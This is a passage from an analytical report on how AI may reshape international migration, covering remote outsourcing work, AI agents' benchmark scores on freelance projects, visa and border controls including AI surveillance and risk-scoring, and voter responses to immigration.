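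Karp's forecast is therefore more convincing for offices than for care homes, and for the United States than for Italy. American firms are among the heaviest users of AI, and without migration the American workforce would shrink by only 8 million by 2050. Italy, with less than a fifth of America's population, would lose almost as many workers. AI may raise incomes most in the United States, which has less demographic need for migrants than many of the countries that will follow it in adopting AI.

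Neither forecast accounts for what the farms did after 1964. If a government keeps migrants out because it expects robots to do the work, the shortage of workers gives firms a reason to buy robots sooner. The policy will then seem right, even if admitting people would have been cheaper. Pritchett estimates that a worker with little schooling typically gains around $25,000 a year by moving from a poor country to a rich one. When a firm automates a job only because the law stops it from hiring that worker, she loses the whole gain, and customers pay for a machine the firm would not otherwise have wanted.

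Migration probably depends more on how quickly robots improve relative to office AI than on how quickly AI improves overall. If robots stay behind, rich countries could have higher incomes, more old people and too few manual workers. Employers would then want many more cleaners, builders and carers from abroad, and perhaps fewer programmers. Grogger and Hanson's model, in which migration depends on the difference in pay in dollars, implies that educated people would make up a growing share of migrants if AI raised skilled pay, but this holds only if employers still want to hire them.

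If robots become able to do most of the jobs that migrants fill today, demand for migrants could collapse. The same robots could make one country many times richer than the rest, so demand could fall just when the reward for moving seems greatest. People might still want to come for safety, public services or a share of the country's wealth, but fewer employers would ask the government to let them in.

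### Workers whom AI attracts

AI also creates jobs that people may cross borders to take. *AI-Motivated Skilled Migration from Overseas in the European Union* (Grabowska, Reinold and Rahimli) cites 2023 research by Yvonne Giesing, which found that German areas with more demand for AI skills also had more migration, at all skill levels. The migration at lower skill levels fits the expansion effect, since well-paid engineers pay for restaurant meals and home cleaning. But a city like Munich attracts AI firms and migrants for many of the same reasons, so it is hard to tell from the correlation which one leads to the other.

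In Germany, workers in areas where employers wanted more AI skills were, on average, no more likely to lose their jobs between 2017 and 2023, although the effects differed by skill. *AI in Demand* (Storm, Gonschor and Schmidt, 2025) found this by linking job advertisements to official employment records. The data end about a year after ChatGPT appeared, before firms could hand whole tasks to AI agents.

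Grabowska and her co-authors asked migrants whether AI had influenced their decision to move, using a survey that Link4Skills, an EU-funded research project, ran from January to June 2025. The sample was 1,280 people from outside the EU who lived in Poland, the Netherlands, Germany or Austria and had some education beyond school or were working towards it. Each person gave four ratings from 0 to 100, showing how important AI-related work and AI-related training had been as reasons to leave home and as reasons to choose the destination. The researchers classed people whose ratings averaged 50 or more as "AI-motivated" migrants, and about 22 percent of the sample fell into this group.

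These migrants were also happier with their lives after the move. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated the recognition of their skills at 74, compared with 58 for the others, and the quality of their jobs at 73, compared with 59. The differences remained after Grabowska and colleagues allowed for age, education, country, employment and other characteristics.

We can't infer from the 22 percent how common the motive is among skilled migrants in general, because the project recruited people through Facebook groups, a paid survey website, employers, universities and the researchers' own contacts, and targeted workers in health care, construction, and science and technology. Two in five respondents had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Before the analysis, the researchers dropped nearly a third of the respondents in these countries, mostly people with missing answers to the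 AI questions, along with some who did not give their gender as male or female. If AI had motivated none of the people dropped, the share among all respondents in these countries would be 15 percent.

Timing is another difficulty. The average respondent had arrived more than five years earlier, well before ChatGPT made AI an everyday topic. Some already worked in AI, but others may have decided only in hindsight that it influenced their move.

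The high satisfaction scores may partly reflect how people use rating sliders. AI-motivated migrants gave higher scores to everything, including their new country's tolerance and their freedom to practise their religion, which an interest in AI jobs seems unlikely to explain. People who tend to choose high scores for every question would score high on both motivation and satisfaction, and Grabowska and her co-authors list this kind of bias among the limits of their data.

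The survey also includes only people who moved, so it cannot show how many would have stayed at home or gone to another country without AI. AI may have changed where they went more than whether they left.

Even on generous assumptions, the number of people migrating because of AI would be small. OECD countries admitted about a million permanent labour migrants in 2024. If AI had motivated 22 percent of them, that would be roughly 230,000 people a year, or less than 4 percent of all permanent immigration to these countries.

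AI researchers are a much smaller group, and they have more to gain from moving than almost anyone. MacroPolo, an American think tank that has since closed, traced the careers of researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Between 2019 and 2022, the share working in the United States fell from 59 to 42 percent, while the share working in China rose from 11 to 28 percent. The share who had taken their first degree in China also rose, from 29 to 47 percent. The United States still employed the largest share in 2022, but its lead in AI had not stopped that share from falling. Researchers in China had less reason to leave once the country had good laboratories of its own.

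## Remote and outsourced work as an alternative to moving

A bookkeeper in Manila can keep the accounts of a firm in Chicago without moving there. Jobs like hers pay better than most local work, which gives people a reason to stay, but AI can now do many of their tasks. If AI replaces these workers, people who can afford to migrate will lose an alternative to migrating. So far, though, outsourcing employment has mostly kept growing, and there is only weak evidence that such jobs keep people from migrating.

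### How much of the gain from moving a remote job provides

Companies in rich countries get work done abroad in three main ways. They pay an outsourcing firm to run a call centre or write software, they open their own office in a cheaper country, or they hire freelancers through an online platform. Patnaik describes rapid growth in these company-owned offices, known in India as global capability centres.

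According to the AI Frontiers commentary *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025), people in developing countries who work remotely for companies in rich countries earn two to four times what manufacturing pays. Moving pays far more. In *The Roots of Global Wage Gaps*, Clemens (2010) studied Indian software workers at a single multinational company, some of whom received American visas effectively at random. Those who moved made the same product with the same technology as those who stayed, but working outside India raised a worker's pay about sixfold.

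Suppose a woman could earn $3,000 a year in a factory, $9,000 writing software in India for a foreign company, or $54,000 doing the same software work in the United States. The software job in India gives her $6,000 of the $51,000 she would gain by moving, or about 12 percent. In the choice model described earlier, that job cuts her odds of leaving by two-thirds if people respond to income ratios (with *e* at 1), and by 30 percent if they respond to dollar gaps (with α at 0.060). The model leaves out the savings, English and foreign contacts she would acquire in the job, which would make it easier to leave later.

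Digital work in poorer countries tends to bring low pay, short contracts or none, and little social protection, according to the introduction to *Digital Labour in a Turbulent Era* (2026). In Venezuela, the pay may not cover workers' living costs. *The global polarisation of remote work* (2021) found that most developing countries had only marginal links to online freelancing platforms, and that the work went mainly to large cities, where skilled people already live.

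*Telemigration and Development* estimates how many more people could work remotely for foreign employers if trade in services became easier. It divides the value of that trade by the average wage to get a rough number of workers. The paper concludes that remote work is unlikely to transform most emerging economies, because trade in services starts from a low level.

### Whether these jobs reduce emigration

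The broadest evidence comes from *The Impact of Offshoring and Migration Policies on Migration Flows* (Beverelli, Orefice and Rocha, 2016). In its model, a company in a rich country gives each task to whoever can do it most cheaply. Migrants get the simplest tasks, workers abroad get moderately difficult ones, and natives get the hardest. When hiring abroad becomes cheaper, workers there take over some tasks that migrants from the same country would have done.

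They tested this on migration from 144 poorer countries to 28 rich ones between 1996 and 2010. They used trade agreements with enforceable rules on matters such as investment and intellectual property as a sign that hiring abroad had become easier. Migration between two countries was 39 to 47 percent lower when their trade agreement had such rules, even after the researchers accounted for the effect of having any trade agreement.

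That estimate is fragile, because nearly every trade agreement contained these rules. Of 4,777 observations with an agreement (each observation is one pair of countries in one year), all but 28 had them. Beverelli and his co-authors could therefore hardly separate the effect of easier offshoring from that of the agreement as a whole. In a simpler version that does not try to separate them, migration was 28 to 29 percent lower. The study is also weak evidence about call centres and software, because the researchers measured offshoring by trade in the parts and products of international supply chains, and they say that their argument applies mainly to unskilled migrants.

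*Offshoring's Implications in ICT Services for Labor and Migration* (Namouchi, 2025) examined information and communication services in Morocco and Tunisia from 2010 to 2024. It found that offshoring created some service jobs but had no significant effect on migration. The study covered only two countries, and offshoring had a small effect on total employment, so the study could easily have missed a modest change in migration. Both governments also encourage emigration.

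Work sometimes moves abroad because a worker cannot enter the destination country. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* examines American companies that failed to get H-1B visas, the main American work visa for skilled foreigners. For every visa refused, the average multinational hired 0.4 people abroad, and the most international of them hired 0.9. Much of the hiring was in China, India and Canada. This shows that employers can treat a worker abroad as a partial substitute for a migrant, but not that someone with a good remote job stops wanting to leave.

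Remote work can even make moving easier, since freelancers can keep their clients when they change country. In *Relocation Without Borders*, Wang, Pan and colleagues identified 15,370 people who had moved between countries while working on a platform, roughly 2 percent of its about 750,000 active workers. They plan to study why these people moved and how their earnings changed.

### How AI changes the demand for distant workers

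AI can make a distant worker more useful to a foreign client. An accountant in Vietnam can use translation software to write to a customer in Germany and ask a chatbot to explain German tax terms. Frey (2025) argues in *Virtual migration* that generative AI and remote platforms could let many more people in poorer countries serve customers in rich ones, which would give them a new way to earn foreign wages without a visa.

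There is some evidence of this kind of help. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026), an essay on Philippine outsourcing by the economist J.C. Punongbayan, cites a study in which customer support workers solved 15 percent more problems per hour with AI assistance. Less experienced workers gained most. But a call centre with that gain needs 15 percent more work to keep all its staff.

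AI also weakens the main reason for sending work abroad, which is cheap labour. Suppose a support desk costs $4 million a year in the United States and $1 million in the Philippines, so moving it saves $3 million. If AI then does three-quarters of the work at negligible cost, the two desks cost $1 million and $250,000, and the saving falls to $750,000. Some companies will decide that this is too little to justify managing a team overseas.

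India's outsourcing firms already face pressure of this kind. The Reuters report *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts* (Ishwarbharath, Abhirami and Suresh, 2026) found that clients were demanding lower prices and using AI to take some work back in-house. The head of Persistent Systems, a mid-sized Indian firm, said clients wanted the same work for 25 to 30 percent less. At those prices, a firm would need 33 to 43 percent more work to earn the same revenue. Some firms have found more work. Persistent's revenue rose 16 percent in April to June 2026, while India's four largest outsourcing firms grew by only 1 to 3 percent.

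### What AI agents can do on freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) measures how much remote work AI can already do from start to finish. It consists of 240 freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder. An AI agent attempts each project, and human evaluators compare the result with a paid professional's work. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

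When the index appeared, the best AI agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects to a professional standard, or 6 out of 240. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, thirteen months after the index appeared, Anthropic reported that that model's successor, Claude Fable 5.2, had scored 41.3 percent, or about 99 projects.

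The index could understate the threat to freelancers, since an agent that falls short on a project may still do most of the work and leave a person only a few hours of corrections. It could also overstate the threat, because clients may not trust an agent with a job or know how to check the result. The index measures what AI can do, but clients may take years to change whom they hire.

### Employment in the Philippines and India

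The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, 3.7 percent more than in 2024, according to The Straits Times. Call centres and related services accounted for 1.68 million of these jobs, up about 60,000. As Punongbayan points out, AI could have eliminated some jobs while firms expanded elsewhere, which these totals would not show, and hiring might have been stronger without AI.

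The Philippine outsourcing industry once aimed to have 2.5 million workers by 2028. *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift* (Quiambao, 2026) reports that the industry now expects between 1.85 and 2.14 million. In the low case, revenue would rise by about 8 percent from its 2025 level while employment would fall by nearly 3 percent. Punongbayan thinks the lower target may partly correct an earlier one that was too ambitious. He also notes that proposed American laws against offshore call centres could discourage clients from expanding in the Philippines, whatever happens with AI.

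India's five largest IT services firms added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). The increase looks large mainly because Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the biggest of the five, was laying people off in 2025. Business Standard puts those layoffs at nearly 20,000 and Reuters at more than 12,000. The latest increase is also small relative to the five firms' combined workforce of over a million.

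By contrast, Mathrubhumi's *Indian IT Headcount Falls 3% in 2026 as Exits Outpace New Hires* (2026) reports a 3 percent fall in headcount at major Indian firms, using figures from Xpheno, a staffing company. The two counts may differ because Xpheno's covers staff in IT and engineering roles. Neither seems to include the offices that foreign companies run for themselves in India, so some jobs lost at the outsourcing firms may have moved to another employer in the same city.

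The effect of AI is also hard to separate from that of an ordinary slump. Business Standard describes several years of weak demand for Indian IT services, which would have slowed hiring even without AI. But a general slump would probably have hit specialist jobs as well as routine ones. Neeti Sharma, who runs the recruitment firm TeamLease Digital, says firms are losing people in software maintenance, manual testing and basic technical support, where AI reduces routine work. Hiring for specialists in AI, cloud computing and cybersecurity is growing by about 16 percent a year, while IT hiring overall has fallen by 3 percent.

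Some forecasts of job losses are much larger than these figures. AI Frontiers wrote in December 2025 that India could lose perhaps half a million jobs in data entry, invoice handling and similar services within three years. The largest IT firms have not lost jobs on that scale, though they do less of this basic office work than other outsourcing companies.

New graduates may be affected first. V. Balakrishnan, a former finance chief of Infosys and another of the five, told Reuters that the industry no longer needs large numbers of entry-level engineers because AI agents can do basic coding. Yet Infosys hired 8,000 new graduates between April and September 2026 and planned to reach 20,000 by the end of the financial year. In the United States, a Stanford study that Punongbayan cites found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had lagged in jobs exposed to AI compared with their peers in other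 jobs, mostly because firms hired fewer of them. The study does not claim that AI caused the difference.

### If the outsourcing jobs disappear

Unlike the very poor, outsourcing workers who lose their jobs can often still afford to emigrate. If the woman in the earlier example lost her software job and could find only factory work, the gain from emigrating would grow again. Her odds of leaving would triple in the ratio version of the model and rise by 43 percent in the dollar version.

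Even so, the number of migrants would be small by world standards. If half the Philippine outsourcing industry's jobs disappeared and one in ten of the people who lost them emigrated, about 95,000 people would leave. That would matter to the Philippines, but it is less than 0.3 percent of the roughly 35 million people who move between countries each year. Both shares are guesses, and the estimate leaves out the shopkeepers, drivers and landlords who depend on outsourcing workers' wages. It also leaves out new graduates who may emigrate because they never get an outsourcing job, since layoff counts don't include them.

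However, the same AI may reduce what these workers could earn abroad. Suppose it halves the pay for the woman's kind of programming everywhere, to $4,500 in India and $27,000 in the United States. She would still earn six times as much by moving, so the ratio version predicts no change in her odds of leaving. The dollar version predicts that her odds fall by about three-quarters, because the gap shrinks from $45,000 to $22,500. If American employers stopped hiring programmers of her kind, there would be no job for her to move to.

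The decline of outsourcing could also close a route abroad, because an Indian IT firm that loses a contract has no reason to send staff to work on it. These firms have long sent some of their staff to work near clients in the United States, and the workers Clemens studied moved within their own company. Business Standard reports that stricter American visa rules have already led the firms to hire more people locally.

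Displaced workers could still emigrate to do a different job. A call-centre agent who speaks good English and has experience with upset customers might retrain as a carer, a job that still needs someone on site. Her old skills would lose much of their value, but in a rich country she could still earn several times what she would at home. A software engineer with ten years' experience may be less willing to become a carer, and may prefer to stay in Bengaluru in a worse job.

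## How entry controls limit migration

Most people who would like to live in a rich country cannot get permission to enter. Where people have been free to move across a large income gap, as much as a fifth of a population has left within ten years. Visas and border checks keep migration far below that level. They also make migration respond less to economic booms, so an AI boom would bring fewer arrivals than the choice models predict.

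### How migration pressure becomes a smaller flow

For many people, the first obstacle is a travel visa. Citizens of poor and politically fragile countries generally need one, according to *The Global Evolution of Travel Visa Regimes* by Czaika, de Haas and Villares-Varela. Applicants usually have to convince a consulate that they have money and will return home, which is hardest for those who would gain most by staying. Airlines help enforce the rule because governments fine them for carrying passengers without the right papers. As a result, some people who could afford a plane ticket pay a smuggler more to take them in a small boat.

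Quotas limit how many qualified applicants can come. The United States issues about 55,000 visas a year through its diversity lottery, which attracts millions of applications. Governments also pay countries along the route to stop migrants before they reach the border. Deportation removes some of those who get through and makes the journey less worthwhile for others.

Suppose that each year 10,000 people in a country want to move to a richer one and can pay for the journey. The richer country issues 1,000 visas, and one in twenty of the other 9,000 people gets in without permission, so 1,450 people migrate in total. If AI doubles the number who want to move and can pay, the quota still admits 1,000, while irregular arrivals rise from 450 to 950. Total migration grows by only 34 percent, and almost half of it is now irregular. This invented example shows how Schellekens could be right about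 undocumented migration even if total migration rises modestly.

### What visas do to arrivals and departures

*The Effect of Visas on Migration Processes* (Czaika and de Haas, 2017) compares migration to and from 38 countries between 1973 and 2012. Its data on visa rules come from the manuals that airlines use to check passengers. Travel visas are meant for tourists and business visitors, but the rules also affect settlement because many migrants arrive as visitors and then find work or a partner.

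In a simple comparison, arrivals were about 27 percent lower where the destination country required a visa. This could understate the effect, since governments may require visas from the countries where they expect the most migrants to come from. Czaika and de Haas therefore used only the differences in visa rules that could be predicted from how similarly two countries vote at the United Nations. Countries that vote alike are less likely to require visas of each other's citizens. With this instrumental-variable method, they estimated that visas reduced arrivals by 67 percent, departures by 88 percent and net migration by 38 percent.

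The method works only if friendly relations affect migration solely through visas. But friendly countries may also trade more, recognise each other's qualifications or recruit each other's workers, so the larger estimates are less reliable than the simple comparison.

Both sets of estimates show fewer departures as well as fewer arrivals. A builder who might never get another visa has a reason to stay for the winter instead of going home and returning in spring. Suppose 1,000 people arrive each year and 600 leave, so net migration is 400. If a visa requirement cuts arrivals to 700 and departures to 350, arrivals fall by 30 percent but net migration falls only to 350, so the migrant population grows almost as fast as before.

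Migration also responds less to the economy where visas are required. Without a visa requirement, an extra percentage point of growth in the destination country was associated with about 1 percent more arrivals and 2 percent fewer departures. With a visa requirement, arrivals hardly changed and departures fell by about 1 percent. Czaika and de Haas did not use the UN votes for this part of the study, so the pattern is only a correlation. It still matters for the claim about AI because most people in poor countries need visas for the countries likely to gain most.

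New visa requirements reduce migration slowly. Arrivals took more than five years to fall by a statistically significant amount, and after ten years they were about 20 percent lower. Czaika and de Haas suggest that the decline was slow because relatives and friends already in the country helped others come through family visas or irregular routes. Removing a visa requirement raised arrivals much faster, by almost 30 percent within three years. Arrivals kept rising for about nine years, perhaps because people who had long wanted to move came first and their families joined them later.

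Other entry laws seem to act faster. Ortega and Peri, in *The effect of income and immigration policies on international migration* (2013), studied migration from 120 countries to 15 rich ones between 1980 and 2006 and found that tighter entry laws reduced arrivals quickly. This may be because these laws cover work and residence permits, whereas a travel visa affects settlement only indirectly. Ortega and Peri also found that migration within the European Union, where citizens need no permit to work, was twice as responsive to income in the destination country.

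### Where people go when a route closes

Some people who cannot enter one country go to another. Bertoli and Fernández-Huertas Moraga (2018) conclude that visa rules have very large effects, which extend beyond the origin and destination countries. If the United States tightened its rules during an AI boom, Canada and Europe might receive some of the people it turned away, even if the Canadian and European economies had gained little from AI.

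Others try another way into the same country, but the evidence on how many do so is mixed. *Closing the tap*, a study of the sea route from North Africa to Italy between 2003 and 2016, found that cutting legal routes had no significant effect on the number of irregular migrants caught there. It also found that restrictions were likely to push more people into the asylum system. A person without a work visa may apply for asylum because no other application is open to them.

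In March 2016 the EU promised Turkey six billion euros in humanitarian aid and visa-free travel for Turks if it stopped people crossing to Greece. *The distinct and damaging impacts of policies externalizing migration control on refugees*, a Population Council summary of research on the deal, reports that over the next twelve months, people unlikely to get asylum shifted to the route from Libya to Italy, while recorded crossings by likely refugees fell on the Greek route with no matching rise elsewhere. The researchers judged how likely people were to get asylum by their nationality, using the share of claims from each country that European governments accepted.

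The researchers call the deal a failure because it diverted the people it was supposed to stop and blocked many with good claims to protection. But it may have reduced the total number of crossings. Frontex, the EU's border agency, recorded about 885,000 crossings on the Greek route in 2015 and 182,000 in 2016, while those on the route to Italy rose only from 154,000 to 181,000. Some of the fall came before the deal, and Balkan countries closed their borders to migrants in the same month, so it is hard to say how much Turkey's efforts contributed.

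Policies can also discourage people before they set out. Beber, Ebert and Sievert (2026) showed 989 men in four Senegalese cities different combinations of European asylum rules and asked how each would affect their plans. Processing claims outside Europe substantially reduced their intention to migrate irregularly. Faster decisions, or a payment card instead of cash benefits, made no difference. These were only stated intentions, which few people act on.

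Some people who enter or stay without permission later become legal residents. *Growing restrictiveness or changing selection?* (de Haas, Natter and Vezzoli, 2018) reports that repeated amnesties have given legal status to 1.75 million people in Italy and 1.4 million in Spain.

### What income gaps do when borders are open

A few pairs of places have a large income gap but no legal barrier to moving between them. Puerto Ricans have been American citizens since 1917 and can live anywhere in the United States. Citizens of the Marshall Islands, a Pacific country once under American administration, have been able to live and work in the United States without a visa since 1986. When Poland, Lithuania and six other formerly communist countries joined the EU in 2004, Britain, Ireland and Sweden immediately opened their labour markets to workers from those countries. The table uses figures from censuses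 and statistical offices.

| Where people left | Average income in the richer place, as a multiple | What happened | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico | About 5 | About 21 percent of the population left, after subtracting returns | 1950–1960 |
| Puerto Rico | About 3 | Population fell by 12 percent, mainly through emigration | 2010–2020 |
| Marshall Islands | More than 10 | Population fell by 20 percent, mainly through emigration | 2011–2021 |
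| Poland | About 2.5, compared with Britain | The share of Poles living abroad rose from about 3 to 6 percent | 2004–2007 |
| Lithuania | About 2.5, compared with Britain | Population fell by 18 percent, mainly through emigration | 2004–2019 |

In all five cases, most people stayed, even when they could have earned several times as much elsewhere. But a far larger share of people left than leave poor countries today. Low-income countries have roughly 700 million people. If people left them at the rate they left Puerto Rico in the 1950s, about 2 percent a year, some 14 million would move annually, more than twice as many as OECD countries now admit permanently from the whole world.

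An estimate based on that comparison could be too low, because people in low-income countries have more to gain from moving to the United States than Puerto Ricans did. Average income in the United States is more than thirty times theirs, even after adjusting for prices. The estimate could also be too high, because they are much less able to pay for the journey. Puerto Ricans could take a cheap flight to New York, and many Poles took a bus to London.

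No country has opened its borders to a large population whose average income is a thirtieth of that country's. Governments usually agree to free movement only with countries that are not much poorer, as the EU did with its new members. Open borders also come with other ties that narrow the income gap. Puerto Rico receives federal money and has the American minimum wage, while Poland and Lithuania gained EU funds, foreign investment and access to a huge market. Polish and Lithuanian incomes then grew much faster than British incomes, which gave people less reason to leave. A country that gained little from AI might get none of this help.

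The 2004 enlargement also shows how one country's controls affect another. Economists working for the British government had predicted net arrivals of 5,000 to 13,000 a year from the new members, assuming Germany would open its labour market too. Germany waited until 2011 to do so. The number of Poles in Britain rose from about 150,000 in 2004 to 690,000 in 2007, according to official Polish estimates, and Britain overtook Germany as their main destination.

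Uneven gains from AI could change migration fastest between countries with free movement. If AI made Ireland grow much faster than Romania, Romanians could move to Ireland for work without a visa or an employer's sponsorship.

### The restrictions of 2024 to 2026

Permanent migration to OECD countries fell for a second year in 2025, by 1.6 percent to 6.1 million people, according to Arab News' *Migration to 'developed' countries declines for second year* (2026). Humanitarian migration fell by 26 percent. Labour migration rose by 13 percent after falling by 21 percent in 2024, but was still about 11 percent below its 2023 level.

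The OECD total changed little, but the changes in individual countries were large. EconoTimes' *OECD Reports Second Straight Decline in Permanent Migration* (2026) reports that permanent migration fell by 32 percent in Britain, 19 percent in Canada and 14 percent in the United States. It rose by 46 percent in Italy, partly because the government admitted more workers in sectors with shortages. Spain's figure rose by 25 percent after the country reformed its residence rules. Portugal's rose by 139 percent, to about 313,700, as officials cleared a backlog of permit applications. Without Portugal, the OECD total would have fallen by nearly 5 percent.

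Policy changes caused only part of the fall in labour migration in 2024. Al Jazeera's *Why is work-related migration to rich countries falling?* (2025) reports that such migration also fell in most EU countries that had not changed their rules. Jean-Christophe Dumont, head of the OECD's migration division, blamed a weaker world economy.

In 2024 the British government stopped most foreign students and care workers from bringing their families, and raised the minimum salary for skilled workers. In July 2025 it limited most new skilled-worker visas to graduate-level jobs and stopped care homes from recruiting abroad. Net migration had exceeded 900,000 in the year to mid-2023. It fell to 204,000 in the year to June 2025 and to 77,000 a year later, according to Xinhua's *Britain's net migration falls to lowest level since 1997, excluding pandemic period* (2026).

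The new rules explain much of the latest fall in net migration, since it came mainly from fewer arrivals from outside the EU. But 738,000 people still moved to Britain that year, and 661,000 left. Tahir (2026), in *UK net migration drops to lowest since 1997*, attributes the fall to departures as well as stricter visas. Many of those leaving were probably students and workers who had come during the earlier surge, so departures may decline in a few years and net migration may rise again without any change in policy. Asylum claims fell by 33 percent and returns of migrants rose by 7 percent, according to EconoTimes' *UK Net Migration Falls to Provisional 77,000* (2026).

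Economists at the Brookings Institution and the American Enterprise Institute, two think tanks, estimated in January 2026 that between 10,000 and 295,000 more people left the United States in 2025 than entered it. They believe this was the first year of negative net migration in at least half a century. The Census Bureau estimated net migration of 1.3 million for the year to July 2025, down from 2.7 million a year earlier. The estimates differ partly because the bureau's year includes the last six months of 2024, before the Trump administration took office.

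The OECD counts more than 1.2 million new permanent immigrants to the United States in 2025. Net migration can still be near zero because this count excludes departures and includes people already in the country who changed their legal status.

In September 2025, President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B visa for a skilled worker living abroad. The order was initially set to last one year. In the earlier example, a programmer gained $45,000 a year by moving from India to the United States, so the fee exceeds two years of that gain. Employers will pay it for a few people they badly want, but for an ordinary programmer it may be cheaper to expand an office in Bengaluru. The fee is a strong barrier in the kind of work where AI might raise American pay.

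The European Union's Pact on Migration and Asylum, whose main rules apply from 12 June 2026, requires border officials to screen irregular arrivals within seven days. People from countries whose citizens rarely get asylum go through a faster procedure at the border, which normally takes up to twelve weeks. Member states must help those that receive the most people by taking in asylum seekers, paying money or sending other support. Frontex recorded about 178,000 irregular crossings in 2025, 26 percent fewer than in 2024. The pact's rules did not yet apply, so they can't explain that fall, and it is too early to measure their effect since.

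These changes happened while AI investment was booming in the United States, and were large enough to outweigh any effect AI might have had on American immigration. Governments can reduce arrivals within a year or two when voters demand it and they are willing to accept the drawbacks.

### More selection as well as more restriction

De Haas and his co-authors recorded 6,505 changes in migration policy in 45 countries, most of them made between 1945 and 2014. They split large reforms into separate measures and judged whether each one gave the migrants it covered more rights or fewer. Unlike the recent restrictions, most of the changes since 1945 (54 percent) made policy less restrictive, while 36 percent made it more restrictive.

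In Western democracies, liberal and restrictive changes to migration policy had roughly balanced since the 1990s. Governments made it easier for students and skilled workers to come, while tightening border controls and some rules on family migration. Policies towards irregular migrants were the only ones to become stricter almost throughout the period. Even low-skilled workers faced fewer restrictions on average, despite politicians' promises to keep them out. De Haas and colleagues conclude that governments were more concerned with choosing who came than with how many came.

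Counting changes is an imperfect way to measure this. A new visa for start-up founders and a ban on recruiting care workers each count as one change, though the ban may affect a hundred times as many people. The researchers gave larger changes more weight, but on a scale of only one to four. They also studied written laws, so the data would not show a consulate refusing more applications under the same law.

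Some of the newest rules continue the trend towards selection. Britain admits fewer workers but still wants graduates with high salaries. Since early 2026, the American H-1B visa lottery has given better-paid applicants a higher chance of winning. Other new rules depart from that trend. De Haas and colleagues found that countries had largely abandoned bans on particular nationalities since the 1970s, but the United States has barred or restricted citizens of a growing list of mostly poor countries since June 2025.

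If governments keep selecting migrants by salary and education, an AI boom will mostly bring in people who could already earn a good living at home. A farm worker in Niger would see the income gap with rich countries widen but have no better chance of a visa. Labour shortages could open particular jobs to such workers. The OECD's *International Migration Outlook 2026* (2026) has a special chapter on how labour migration can help with shortages in long-term care. Robots do this work poorly, and Britain has just closed it to recruits from abroad.

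China is an extreme case of a country that could gain greatly from AI and still attract few migrants. Its 2020 census counted only about 850,000 foreigners on the mainland, or 0.06 percent of the population. It has tried to recruit a small elite rather than large numbers of workers, using a programme for foreign experts that began in 2008 and a visa for young science and technology graduates that began in October 2025. The Gulf states, by contrast, admit millions of workers but rarely let them settle. How many people move because of AI will therefore depend partly on which countries get rich from it.

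### AI in border control

AI can make entry controls cheaper to run. Watching a long border used to require guards to monitor screens. Towers on the border between the United States and Mexico now use AI to tell a person from a cow or a car, and alert an agent only when they detect a person. This saves labour, but agents still have to reach the people detected, and detection doesn't stop those who want to be found so that they can claim asylum.

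There is little good evidence that surveillance reduces crossings. A 2019 study of an earlier generation of towers in Arizona, led by the geographer Samuel Chambers, found that migrants had moved to rougher ground outside the cameras' view, and that the locations of deaths had shifted in the same direction. The equipment also breaks. In October 2024, NBC News reported that, according to an internal Border Patrol memo, about 150 of the 500 cameras on the agency's main tower system were not working.

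Border Patrol arrests on the Mexican border fell from about 2.2 million in the 2022 fiscal year to 238,000 in 2025. Limits on asylum, Mexican enforcement and the threat of deportation all changed in that period, so they are more likely causes than the border cameras, which were there throughout.

AI may matter more in visa offices and inside the country than at the border, since many irregular migrants arrive legally and then stay longer than allowed. In April 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement gave Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for software to choose people for deportation and track overstays.

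Predicting who will overstay is hard even with a good model, because most visitors go home. Suppose 200 out of 10,000 applicants would overstay, and a program correctly classifies 90 percent of them and 90 percent of the rest. It flags 180 of the 200, along with 980 people who would have left on time. If officials refuse everyone it flags, 84 percent of the refusals are mistakes. These mistakes mainly harm the applicants and the relatives they wanted to visit, and do little harm to the government.

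Such programs can also discriminate. Until 2020 the British Home Office used software that rated visa applicants red, amber or green, partly by nationality. Campaigners who took the government to court argued that the ratings were self-reinforcing, because refusals of people from one country helped to mark later applicants from that country as risky. The Home Office withdrew the software before the case was heard. Applicants may never learn that a program rated them a risk, so they have little chance of correcting the rating.

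The EU's AI Act classes many uses of AI in migration, asylum and border control as high-risk, so they need human oversight and checks on the quality of their data. Human rights groups argue that the law leaves too many exceptions for police and border agencies. They also object to surveillance that helps a government stop people before they reach its territory, because anyone fleeing persecution loses the chance to ask for asylum.

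Governments also use AI to forecast arrivals. Researchers working with the EU's asylum agency built a system that combines internet searches, news of events in sending countries and records of border crossings to predict asylum applications up to four weeks ahead. The forecasts give officials time to find beds and interpreters, or to send more guards. Officials cannot use the system to predict how many people will come in 2035 if AI widens income gaps, because that depends on wars and elections that nobody can predict from current data.

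Cheaper enforcement could offset some of the migration pressure that AI creates. The countries that gain most from AI will have more money and better tools for border control, while the people trying to enter will have fewer resources. But those people will have some of the same technology. A chatbot can already explain visa rules, translate documents and help someone write a convincing application.

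## How voters in destination democracies respond

Immigration usually increases the vote for parties that want less of it. The effect is often modest, and it depends on who arrives, where they settle and whether local people get to know them. AI could also push voters towards these parties by threatening their jobs, even if no more migrants come. Voters could therefore elect governments that restrict immigration before wider income gaps have led many people to migrate.

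### What happens when more immigrants arrive

Comparing votes in places with many and few immigrants can mislead, because immigrants choose where to live. They may avoid hostile towns or go where there are plenty of jobs, and places with plenty of jobs may vote differently even without immigrants. Researchers therefore look for cases where something other than local opinion decided where migrants went.

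In *Immigration and Voting for the Far Right*, Halla, Wagner and Zweimüller studied the Freedom Party of Austria (FPÖ), a far-right party that turned against immigration in 1986. The party's vote share rose from less than 5 percent in the early 1980s to almost 27 percent in 1999. The researchers tracked changes within about 2,000 communities over several decades, which removes the effect of permanent differences between communities, such as a conservative tradition. When the share of residents without Austrian citizenship rose by one percentage point, the FPÖ's vote share rose by about 0.16 percentage points.

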